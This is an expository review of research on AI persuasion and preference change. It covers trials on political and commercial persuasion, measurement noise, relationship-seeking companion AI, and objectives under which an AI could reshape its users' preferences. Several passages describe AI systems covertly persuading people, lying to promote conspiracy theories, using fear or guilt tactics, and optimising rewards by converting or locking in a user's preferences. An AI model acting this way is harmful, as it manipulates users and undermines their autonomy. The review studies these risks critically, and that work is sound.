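"Percentage point" has two meanings in this research. Hackenburg and colleagues use it to mean one point of average agreement on a 0–100 scale. Velez and colleagues also used it to mean a share of people. They treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour, and a neutral or opposed answer as a vote against. By this count, the covert arguments changed about 1% of votes and the open conversation changed 21%.

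On Velez and colleagues' five-point scale, the open conversation moved the average answer by 0.49 points, about 12% of the distance from one end to the other. The average movement for AI in the debater trial was about the same size, so comparing that 21 with the debater trial's 13 points would wrongly suggest that Velez and colleagues' chatbot was much more persuasive. Counting votes gives a high figure when many people are close to the line between neutral and support. It misses anyone who moves from strong to mild opposition, and it is less precise. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect on votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the vote count alone could not show whether eight weeks of covert argument had any effect.

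The score depends just as much on what the control group does. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, or 41% more. These figures imply effects of about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. The conversation would score about 10 against a control group that had read nothing persuasive, but about 3 against one that had read the message.

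Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on questions of public policy, investment and health. Their control group read cards that favoured one side. This was a demanding comparison, since the scores measure how much more the AI persuaded people than the cards did. In the health experiments, one version of the AI was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views. It may still have had an effect, because the cards were themselves persuasive, and more so for health than for the other subjects.

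### How long the change lasts

Most trials measure attitudes within minutes of the conversation. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants in their attitude trials five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

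Other results cover shorter periods. Before their main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced account. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. They had planned a second survey on basic income four weeks after the first but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the 21-point shift lasted. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with an AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, while conversations meant to strengthen those views had no such effect. A score based only on which side people take would miss this loss of confidence.

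Carroll and colleagues' definition counts a temporary change as influence. But an effect that almost entirely disappears within a year is weak evidence that one conversation lastingly changed what people want. Repeated conversations might sustain the change. Velez and colleagues found no sign in weekly surveys of an effect building up over eight weeks, but their covert chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, so the study is a poor test of frequent persuasion.

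### Attitudes, actions and wants

Trials can measure people's actions as well as their survey answers, and actions may seem better evidence of what people want. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, invited 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions about issues such as nuclear disarmament and the treatment of pigs. In two experiments, a persuasive conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of eight for getting people to sign.

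The correlations between the two effects were 0.05 and 0.18, but they are based on only 15 and 8 experimental conditions, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. The two effects also occurred mainly in different groups. Attitudes changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Many of those who signed were probably acting on a preference they already had.

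The charity trial by Hackenburg and colleagues has a similar ambiguity. They gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The AI was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Participants may have come to care more about children abroad, or they may have already cared just as much and learned that small sums help. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

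Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, came closer to measuring what people want. They asked 2,012 frequent readers to choose an e-book to receive and secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Among participants who used a search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. Among those who used an AI instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did. The researchers then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions.

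People whom the AI had steered valued their books as much as anyone else, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign of conviction. But most people in every condition preferred a dollar to the book, so the AI may mostly have influenced choices that participants cared little about. The researchers then revealed which books had sponsors and repeated the offer. The share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points in the conditions with a persuasive AI (roughly one in seven of those who had kept it) and by about 1 point with the search engine. So some people wanted the book only while they didn't know how the AI had recommended it.

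The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that took part in the debater and petition trials, has studied nearly 100,000 people in its research on AI influence. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen's talk about this work, defines influence as convincing someone to do, believe or feel something they otherwise wouldn't have. The institute's largest persuasion study, with 77,000 participants, found effects of 12 to 16 percentage points for the most advanced models. Its researchers could also train small open models to be equally persuasive. Gausen's definition does not mention wants, and few of the outcomes in these trials isolate a want.

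| Outcome | Kind of outcome | How it could change while the person's underlying wants stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Support for basic income or another policy | Policy attitude | The person has new beliefs about what the policy would do |
| Rating of a statement in PUPPET | Belief | The person has a new view of how to get what they want |
| Signing a petition | Action | A supporter gets round to signing |
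| Donating part of a bonus | Action | The person learns what a small donation achieves |
| Choosing a book | Choice | The person relies on the AI's description of the books |
| Preferring one health supplement to another | Stated preference | The person has new beliefs about benefits and side effects |

The supplement question comes from Akbulut and colleagues, who asked participants to choose between a stronger product with more side effects and a milder one. The question is directly about a preference, but someone who switches may care as much as before about avoiding side effects and now think they are less likely. Voting trials have the same problem. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* describes experiments in which a conversation of about six minutes moved Americans' support for a presidential candidate by nearly four points out of 100. A voter who changes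 candidates may have changed their political priorities, or only their beliefs about which candidate serves those priorities.

Some evidence suggests that persuasion worked largely by changing beliefs. Across the conditions in the debater trial, the number of factual claims a persuader made very closely predicted the effect on attitudes. In the petition experiments, attitudes moved most in the conditions where participants reported learning most. These comparisons between conditions do not prove that information caused the shifts, but they suggest that the AI often changed which policies people favoured by changing what they thought those policies would achieve. The trials therefore support the claim that AI can change people's preferences between policies, products and candidates, at least for a short time. They provide much weaker evidence that AI changed the goals behind those preferences.

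### Persuasive strength and wrongdoing

None of these scores shows whether the AI wronged anyone. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), researchers prompted several models to argue for or against conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower average belief, and arguing for the truth gave them no consistent advantage. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy theory also rated the AI as more informative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against, so their approval is no better a guide to whether the AI wronged them than influenced Bob's approval was in his case.

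Manipulation can also wrong someone without changing their mind. Akbulut and colleagues define it as influence that gets around a person's capacity to reason, and they treat that as a harm in itself. In their policy experiments, a model explicitly told to manipulate used tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for a model given only a hidden goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's views or actions. Shen and colleagues found a similar result when they applied four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to the PUPPET conversations. Of the nine resulting measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the size of people's belief changes, and the relationship was weak.

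In the basic income experiment, the covert chatbot changed attitudes only about a tenth as much as the open conversation, but it is arguably more objectionable. Participants could easily tell that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, and were far less likely to notice this about the covert chatbot. They had all consented to a study that might include persuasive material. If a company secretly used such a chatbot to persuade its customers, many people would consider it worse than an open argument.

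Researchers have to add a standard to judge the influence they measure. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that most research on AI persuasion does not examine whether people regard that persuasion as legitimate. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose deliberative polls as the standard. In these polls, citizens study balanced material and discuss an issue before they answer. They found that language models tended to move opinion in the same direction as four such polls had, which is some evidence that the models' influence was beneficial overall. But the evidence concerns average opinion, so it cannot show whether an AI treated a particular person fairly, and it is hard to see what the equivalent of a deliberative poll would be for a taste in videos.

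### The case for measuring persuasive strength

Persuasive strength is still worth measuring. People who disagree about basic income can agree on how far a chatbot moved support for it, so a regulator can use the score without first deciding which opinions are good. The score also allows comparisons between systems. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. A developer could use such results to decide which models need the most protection against misuse.

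Automated tests are cheaper than randomized trials, but as Gausen argues, they can show only that a model produces persuasive arguments. A randomized trial can measure how well those arguments work, which also depends on who reads them, what the readers already think and how long they have been talking to the AI.

Evaluators can also use the score to help estimate how much harm persuasion could do, if they combine it with a measure of exposure. A model that moves people by 13 points in a paid 14-minute conversation will have little effect on an election if its users hardly ever discuss politics with it. In the weeks before the 2026 midterms, only about 0.7% of conversations on Velez and colleagues' platform concerned those elections. The researchers recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use, as well as how persuasive it is.

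## Telling a changed preference from a changed answer

In persuasion trials, researchers infer influence from people's answers, but someone can answer a question differently on two occasions without wanting anything different. The choice may have been close, or the second survey may have used different wording. Before concluding that an AI system changed what people want, an evaluator needs to know how much people's answers change without it.

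### How often people reverse themselves

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured this with a moral question that no AI was trying to influence. Participants read about two hypothetical patients and chose which of them should get the only available kidney. Each description listed eight facts, such as the patient's years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants took part in up to five sessions, about two days apart on average, and made 60 choices in each. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the positions of the patients shuffled so that people would not remember them. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

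The researchers define response stability as the share of a participant's answers to a repeated comparison that match that participant's most common answer. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten has a stability of 80% and an instability of 20%. Average instability ranged from about 6% to 20% and was higher when the facts were more evenly split between the two patients. Seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient in the easiest comparisons, while four favoured each patient in the hardest.

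An instability of 20% is more than half of what random answers would produce. The measure counts departures from the participant's more common answer, so someone who tossed a coin every time would average only 34% to 38% over six to ten answers.

An evaluator who asks people twice and counts those whose two answers differ will get a higher number than Keswani and colleagues' instability. If someone gives their less common answer with probability p each time, two of their answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is about 11% when p is 6%, and 32% when p is 20%. (The average in a real sample would be somewhat lower, because people differ in how consistent they are.)

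### What a noise level allows an evaluator to claim

Suppose that 10% of people reverse their answer between two surveys when they have not used an AI system, and 14% reverse it when they have. The evaluator can attribute only the difference, 4 percentage points, to the AI, and only if people were randomly assigned to use it or not and both groups answered the same questions the same length of time apart. The evaluator can't take the noise level from another study, because instability varied about threefold within the kidney study alone.

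The share of people whose preference changed is not quite 4% either. Call that share a, and suppose that random reversals are as common among these people as among everyone else. A random reversal hides a real change in one case out of ten, so

0.14 = 0.90a + 0.10(1 − a)

which gives a = 0.05. The AI changed what 5% of people want, and 4.5% both changed and gave a different answer. The other 9.5% who reversed their answers want what they wanted before.

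Suppose Bob, one of these participants, rejected conspiracy content in the first survey and asked for it in the second. Given these numbers, there is only about a one in three chance that he has moved into his influenced state. If the evaluator had asked him twice before and twice after, and he had rejected the content both times before and asked for it both times after, the chance would be about 89%, assuming his random errors were independent. Asking several times before and after is therefore much more useful for judging individuals than asking once before and once after.

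The calculation also assumes that the AI did not change how noisy people's answers are. A month of tiring conversations could make people answer more carelessly and raise the reversal rate from 10% to 14% without changing what anyone wants. A third survey would help distinguish the two cases, because people with a new preference should mostly repeat their new answer, while those who answered carelessly should often go back to their old one.

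Sample size matters too. With 404 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 4-point difference would run from about −0.5 to 8.5, so the AI might have had no effect. With 1,000 in each group, it would run from 1.2 to 6.8, which excludes zero.

A difference between two group averages needs no separate subtraction for noise, because the control group's answers already contain it.

### Noise or a change of priorities

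Reversals on six repeated questions say little about why people reversed. Keswani and colleagues therefore also fitted a statistical model to each participant's answers in each session, predicting the choices from the eight facts. They had the models from two sessions judge the same 10,000 random pairs of patients and calculated how far they agreed beyond chance:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

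If the two models agree on 80% of the pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6. Model stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation of −0.12).

One kind of stability can occur without the other. A participant who always weighs the facts the same way but finds many choices close will have unstable answers and a stable model. If a participant comes to care more about waiting time, the model changes, but they may still answer the six repeated comparisons the same way. The researchers split participants at the median of each measure and inferred what was happening in each group.

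| Answers | Model | People | What Keswani and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They rely more and more on the facts they consider most important |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, starting from a more complex way of deciding |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They keep weighing many facts, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They change the weight they give to different facts, or answer partly at random |

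These inferences are tentative. Each model is based on only 60 answers, so someone who answers noisily will produce a different model each time even if their priorities stay the same. If noise affected both kinds of stability, we would expect them to correlate, as they do (0.65). The last group's shift in weights rose strongly from session to session, but some of that rise was inevitable because the measure adds up the squared changes so far and can never fall.

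Their prediction test is better evidence of real change. The researchers trained a model on a participant's answers from one session and tested it on later sessions. If the answers varied only because of constant noise, the model would be wrong equally often no matter how much later the test came. For the people whose answers and models were both unstable, errors increased with distance from the training session in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed significance. Either some of these people's priorities changed within two weeks, with no AI involved, or their answers became noisier as they grew tired of the task.

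Even a real shift is hard to interpret. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have been saving effort, in which case an AI system should probably go by their earlier, more careful answers. Or they may have worked out what they care about, in which case it should go by the later ones. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell which happened from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

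Some people may have had no preference to begin with. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply sixty years of survey research to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training language models on people's ratings. They describe "non-attitudes", answers from people who have no view but reply anyway, perhaps to be cooperative, and preferences that people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. Answers of the second kind reveal something about the person but may not survive a change of context. If someone has no view on kidney allocation and a chatbot gets them to think about it, the chatbot has created a preference, and there is no earlier one to measure a change from.

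Ghafouri and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that inconsistent answers cancel out in an average. When they removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Even a consistent answer may not mean what the researcher thinks. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass every consistency test. If an AI system taught that rater to read it as "emotionally supportive", the ratings would change and stay changed, though the rater might value information and support as much as before.

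### Stable statements, unstable choices

People's general views about AI seem steadier than their choices between kidney patients. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries each wrote a few sentences about how they wanted AI systems to behave. About two years later, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (*PRISM-X*, 2026) went back to 530 of them and showed them what they had written. Of these, 92.0% agreed or strongly agreed that the statement still reflected their preferences, even though the share who used language models every day had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%.

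But 46.8% edited the statement when they had the chance. Since 92% had endorsed their old statement, at least 38.8% of participants both endorsed it and changed it. Judging by endorsement, an evaluator would conclude that at most 8% had changed their minds, rather than the almost half implied by edits. The edits averaged 121 characters. Kirk and colleagues call that small, but it is about the length of a sentence, and the original statements were only two to five sentences long. When they sorted the statements by theme, only the wish for personalized guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

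Agreeing with one's own words is also an easy test to pass. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the study showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and some praised the response they had turned down. The comparison with PRISM-X is loose, because its participants saw statements they really had written, on a subject they had thought about. Still, people will accept much of what a survey tells them they think. PRISM-X would have been a stricter test if it had asked participants to write a new statement before showing them the old one.

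Wu also cites experiments in which swaps like these changed people's later choices between faces and their voting intentions. A survey can therefore alter the preference it is supposed to measure, which is another reason to have a control group that answers all the same questions.

The PRISM-X participants were far less consistent about particular choices. Each talked to four language models at once, then rated the four conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked the models. The model with the highest rating was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials, so in almost a third of cases the favourite depended on the form of the question, within a few minutes. The model they spoke to first, or wrote to most, matched their stated favourite even less often, about 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks.

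General statements are stable, but they may be too broad to show a small change in which system someone prefers. Specific choices can show such a change, but they are much noisier.

### When the question changes the answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's answers without changing their preferences. They taught participants a delivery game in which a vehicle loses 1 point for each move and gains 1 for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths. Because everyone had learned the same point values, the researchers knew which reward function the answers were supposed to express.

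People can judge paths differently even when they use the same points. Suppose the destination is six moves away. One path spends three moves collecting three coins in the wrong direction and has 0 points so far. Another spends three moves heading straight for the destination and has −3. Someone who adds up the points so far, called the partial return, will prefer the first path. But that path ends nine moves from the destination, so its best possible final score is 41, while the second path can still reach 44. Someone who judges how good the decisions were will prefer the second path because it has lower regret, meaning it lost fewer points compared with the best possible play.

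Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move participants towards one rule or the other, and compared their answers with those of a control group.

| What the researchers did | People per group | Moved answers towards points so far? | Moved answers towards quality of decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number for each path | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to calculate and use it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
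| Taught it in one game and tested it in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Not significantly |

In the last experiment, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while the group that moved towards points so far was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" In a further experiment, using a game that involved chance, a new wording did not significantly move people towards the intended rule but did move them towards the regret rule. The groups were small, so the non-significant results may only mean that the experiments could not detect a modest effect.

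The claim that preferences stayed fixed depends on the study's design. The researchers taught everyone the points and tested whether they understood the game, but nobody knows what participants cared about beyond the points. The reworded question is also arguably a different question, so people could answer it differently without anyone having influenced them.

Anyone scoring AI influence could mistake a changed answer for a changed preference. An algorithm that assumed people always judge by adding up the points scored so far would infer different reward functions from two groups that had learned the same one. Similarly, if a video app began to display the length of each video, its users might click on different videos without any change in taste, and a comparison of clicks before and after would wrongly record one. Evaluators can guard against this by asking users outside the product what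 they prefer, with the same wording and display each time.

### Wanting more while liking less

A lasting change can still be hard to classify, because "preference" covers both how much people enjoy something and how strongly they are drawn to it. Kirk and colleagues measured the two separately in the UK AI Security Institute's four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI. They ran a second trial alongside it, in which 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. In the longer trial, they randomly assigned each participant to talk for 5 to 10 minutes a day to one of five versions of Meta's Llama model, two of them relationship-seeking and two relationship-avoiding. They also randomized whether participants discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations.

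| Outcome in the four-week trial | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, averaged over the month | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations |
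| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

Most of these effects were strongest for the moderately relationship-seeking version, and people liked the most intense version less. A single session with the relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on people's intentions a month later, so the increase in the longer trial seems to have required repeated contact.

In a talk about the results, Gausen says that people sought more AI companionship even as they enjoyed it less. Both claims need some qualification. The fall in enjoyment was small. People's ratings of how engaging they found the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month. Slightly more than half of the narrowing in the ratings gap between the two kinds of AI came from higher ratings for the relationship-avoiding versions, which rose by 0.19 points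 per session.

The evidence that people "sought" companionship is mostly what they said they intended to do. Kirk and colleagues included one test of behaviour, in which participants at the end of the study could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their AI, and 44% chose to say goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, though participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials. Within the longer trial, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions of the AI did not differ significantly on this test on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version.

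The trial suggests measuring whether a gap between wanting and liking grows over time. Kirk and colleagues used sadness at the end of the week to stand for wanting. Subtracting one score from the other would be awkward, because a point of sadness is not equivalent to a point of engagement. They instead estimated whether each person's liking and wanting were rising or falling.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
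|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues describe the 23.0% of people who wanted the AI more while liking it less as showing signals of dependency. As with the kidney choices, we have to compare that figure with what noise alone would produce. The classification uses only whether each person's wanting and liking rose or fell, so it includes people whose ratings barely moved. Choosing both directions by coin toss would put about 25% of people in each of the four groups. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking AI instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. Together with the odds ratio they report, this implies rates of roughly 25% with the relationship-seeking AI and 21% with the relationship-avoiding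 one. Most people who showed the pattern with the first would therefore probably have shown it with the second too. The effect was larger, at one extra case for every 11 people, when people who discussed personal matters with a relationship-seeking AI were compared with those who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one.

The measure also records whether Bob enjoys the videos, which his table leaves out. Influenced Bob gives 100 to seeing conspiracy content. He could give that score because he loves the videos, or because he can't leave them alone even though he no longer enjoys them much. Many people would judge the AI differently in these two cases.

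### Whether the gap shows harm

The idea that wanting can separate from liking comes partly from research on addiction, in which people pursue a drug or a bet that gives them less and less pleasure. That link makes the pattern look worrying, but the trial did not find that relationship-seeking AI made people's lives worse. The 95% confidence interval for its effect on emotional health runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any benefit or harm to the average user over a month is likely to be small. The trial could still have missed serious harm to a small number of vulnerable people.

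Discussing personal matters left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed politics seemed to have improved, while those who discussed personal matters had stayed about the same. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a missed benefit more than a direct harm, though the comparison is between two trials that recruited participants separately.

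A gap between wanting and liking can also be healthy. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement fades in good marriages while attachment deepens. But they reply that people in a good relationship also come to feel better understood, whereas in the trial this feeling declined by 1.7 points a week, and faster with the more relationship-seeking versions. This weakens the comparison with marriage but doesn't rule it out, because over the whole month people still felt considerably better understood by the relationship-seeking versions than by the others.

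People's use of AI companions may change in different ways over time. In interviews for *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), some users described a practical or casual habit that grew into something like friendship. Others had settled into a less intense bond, or no longer needed the companion once a difficult period had passed. A measurement in the first month could look the same for all of them. Interviews can't show how common each pattern is, but these are a reason not to treat an early rise in wanting as the start of an addiction.

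Kirk and colleagues think the more likely danger is that heavy use displaces healthier activities. Their trial was not well suited to testing this, because it paid people to attend short sessions on a fixed schedule. A better test would let people use a companion as much as they liked and record what they gave up for it. It could also follow those who wanted the companion more and liked it less, to see whether they tried to cut down and succeeded.

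## Eight objectives for an AI that can change its user's preferences

Even a perfect measurement of someone's wants would not tell a designer which objective to give the AI. In the paper that introduced the DR-MDP, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They assume that the designer knows every reward function the person could come to have and how the AI's actions would move the person from one to another. No designer knows this, but the assumption strengthens their argument, because better measurement can't fix an objective that fails even with this knowledge.

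The paper opens with the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. The assistant will refuse if it serves her earlier preferences and place the order if it serves her current ones. If it was trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it might ease her worries about her health until she is content to eat badly.

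An objective settles such cases by specifying which of a person's cognitive states is used to rate each step. Let r_t(θ) be the rating of step t under cognitive state θ, written R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) in full. The person's actual state at step t is θ_t, the horizon is H steps, and θ_H is the person's state after the AI's last action. E stands for expected value.

| Objective | What the AI maximizes | Who rates each step |
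|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | E[Σ_t r_t(θ_t)] | The person as they are at that step |
| Final reward | E[Σ_t r_t(θ_H)] | The person as they are at the end |
| Initial reward | E[Σ_t r_t(θ_0)] | The person as they were at the start |
| Natural-shifts reward | E[Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ given inaction) · r_t(θ)] | The person as they would have been without the AI |
| Constrained real-time reward | E[Σ_t r_t(θ_t)], using only policies that do not influence the person | The person as they are at that step |
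| Myopic reward | E[r_t(θ_t)], for each step separately | The person as they are at that step |
| Privileged reward | E[Σ_t r_t(θ*)] | One version of the person, θ*, that the designer chooses |

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, allows only policies that every version of the person rates at least as high as inaction.

Bob's ratings show how much the choice matters. The table scores two policies over three steps, with Bob starting in his natural state.

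| Objective | AI always does nothing | AI always shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | 30 | 100 |
| Final | 30 | 300 |
| Initial | 30 | −300 |
| Natural-shifts | 30 | −300 |
| Constrained real-time | 30 | Not allowed |
| Myopic (first step only) | 10 | −100 |
| Privileged, with natural Bob as θ* | 30 | −300 |
| Privileged, with influenced Bob as θ* | −300 | 300 |

Bob and his ratings are the same in every row, but whether the AI should convert him depends on the objective.

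### Real-time reward

The argument for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Bob rates the first showing of the content −100 and each later showing 100. Over H steps, always showing it therefore scores 100H − 200, while doing nothing scores 10H.

| Horizon | AI always does nothing | AI always shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
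| 3 | 30 | 100 |

After two steps the AI has only just made up for the loss from converting Bob, so inaction is still ahead. From three steps onward, converting him scores higher, and its lead grows by 90 with each further step. A stronger objection from natural Bob would only delay this. If he rated the content at −1,000, converting him would score higher than inaction from a horizon of thirteen steps.

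A defender of real-time reward could reply that if the numbers are right, the AI should convert Bob. If conversion were so bad for him, natural Bob would have rated it low enough to prevent it. Carroll and colleagues answer that natural Bob would then have to choose his rating strategically, based on influenced Bob's ratings and the length of the horizon. To prevent conversion over ten steps, his rating would have to be below −800. Influenced Bob could respond by raising his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting them.

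Real-time reward can favor influence that a person opposes both before and after it happens. In another of their examples, the person rates inaction 5 and influence 0 before the AI has influenced them, and rates them 25 and 20 afterwards. The person prefers inaction by 5 points in both states. But over three steps, inaction scores 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The AI does best by moving the person into the state with the higher ratings.

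Someone who believes a rating of 25 means a better moment than a rating of 5 might accept this result, since the person ends up happier. But Carroll and colleagues think the AI should respect a judgment that all versions of the person share. Either way, real-time reward depends on comparing ratings across states of mind.

### Final reward

People often understand events better in hindsight, which is a reason to let the person at the end rate everything that came before. The drawback is that the AI can choose who that person will be. Under real-time reward, a rating of −1,000 from natural Bob would have protected him at any horizon up to twelve steps. Under final reward, no rating from natural Bob could protect him for even one step, because his objection is never counted. If the AI does nothing, Bob is still natural afterwards and gives the step 10. If it shows him the content, he becomes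 influenced Bob and gives the step 100.

Alice's case has the same structure. If her assistant calms her worries about food, she will approve of what it did, even though she would have been horrified before the change, and her earlier preferences will no longer count.

### Initial reward and lock-in

Initial reward can give the AI a reason to influence a person even though it counts only the person's starting preferences. It protects Bob when he starts in his natural state, but not when he starts as a conspiracy theorist. In that case, always showing him the content scores 300 over three steps and doing nothing scores −300, so the AI keeps showing it. Bob would have returned to his natural state after one step if the AI had left him alone. If he ever returned to it by chance, the best policy would be to convert him again, whatever he said at the time.

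Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*, when an AI keeps a person unnaturally attached to one reward function. Their example is a therapy chatbot whose designers learn what a new client values and then train the chatbot to maximize it over many conversations. If the client initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage those patterns, even if the client would later have questioned them. Asking the client again from time to time may not help, because the chatbot may already have influenced the answer. Bob, for example, would ask for more conspiracy content after being influenced.

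They also work through a case based on *Overcooked*, a video game in which players cook soup together. In their version, a human plays with a robot and comes to enjoy whichever task they do. A player who at first cares only about carrying plates would care equally about plates and onions after delivering a single onion. A robot that maximizes the player's initial reward therefore has a reason to stop the player from ever delivering that onion. A robot that maximizes real-time reward has a reason to get the player to deliver it, because each soup needs three onions but only one plate, so someone who enjoys delivering onions has more to enjoy. The robot could block the plates until the player delivers an onion.

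The term "lock-in" comes from discussions of whole societies. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce them in what they write, and then learn from people whom that writing has influenced. The paper hypothesizes that this loop will eventually lead a population to converge on false beliefs. Repeatedly retraining on what people currently believe can cause this kind of lock-in, even if no designer chooses initial reward. Much the same remedy failed to help influenced Bob. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* also models a population rather than one user, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, who is connected to whom, and how much people differ.

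### The writer's curse

Optimizing initial reward can also move people away from the preferences it is meant to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, which is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and rate each step of it at −10.

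Under initial reward, the assistant's best policy is to turn Derek into a poet and keep encouraging him forever. Over ten steps as an unhappy poet, Derek would lose 100 by his own ratings at the time, but the objective doesn't count this loss. Only life as a poet can satisfy his ambition, and that life destroys the ambition, so the assistant changes his preferences in order to satisfy the old ones. The loss has no limit, because the example would work just as well if the unhappy poet rated each step at −1,000.

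Derek's case is less clear than Bob's. He wanted to write poetry even if it made him unhappy, and some people admire artists who make that choice. Carroll and colleagues object to an AI keeping someone constantly unhappy for a goal they no longer hold. That seems right if Derek wants to stop, but the assistant that never encourages him leaves his greatest ambition unfulfilled.

A further, admittedly less plausible example scores the AI's influence by both the user's initial preferences and his later ones. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one and rates this at −1. If the AI makes him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three, he will drink two. His original self rates this at 0, but the anxious Charlie, who worries about missing his new target, rates it at −5. Compared with a day without the AI's influence,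 each such day is one point better by his initial preferences and four points worse by his preferences at the time.

### Removing influence from the objective

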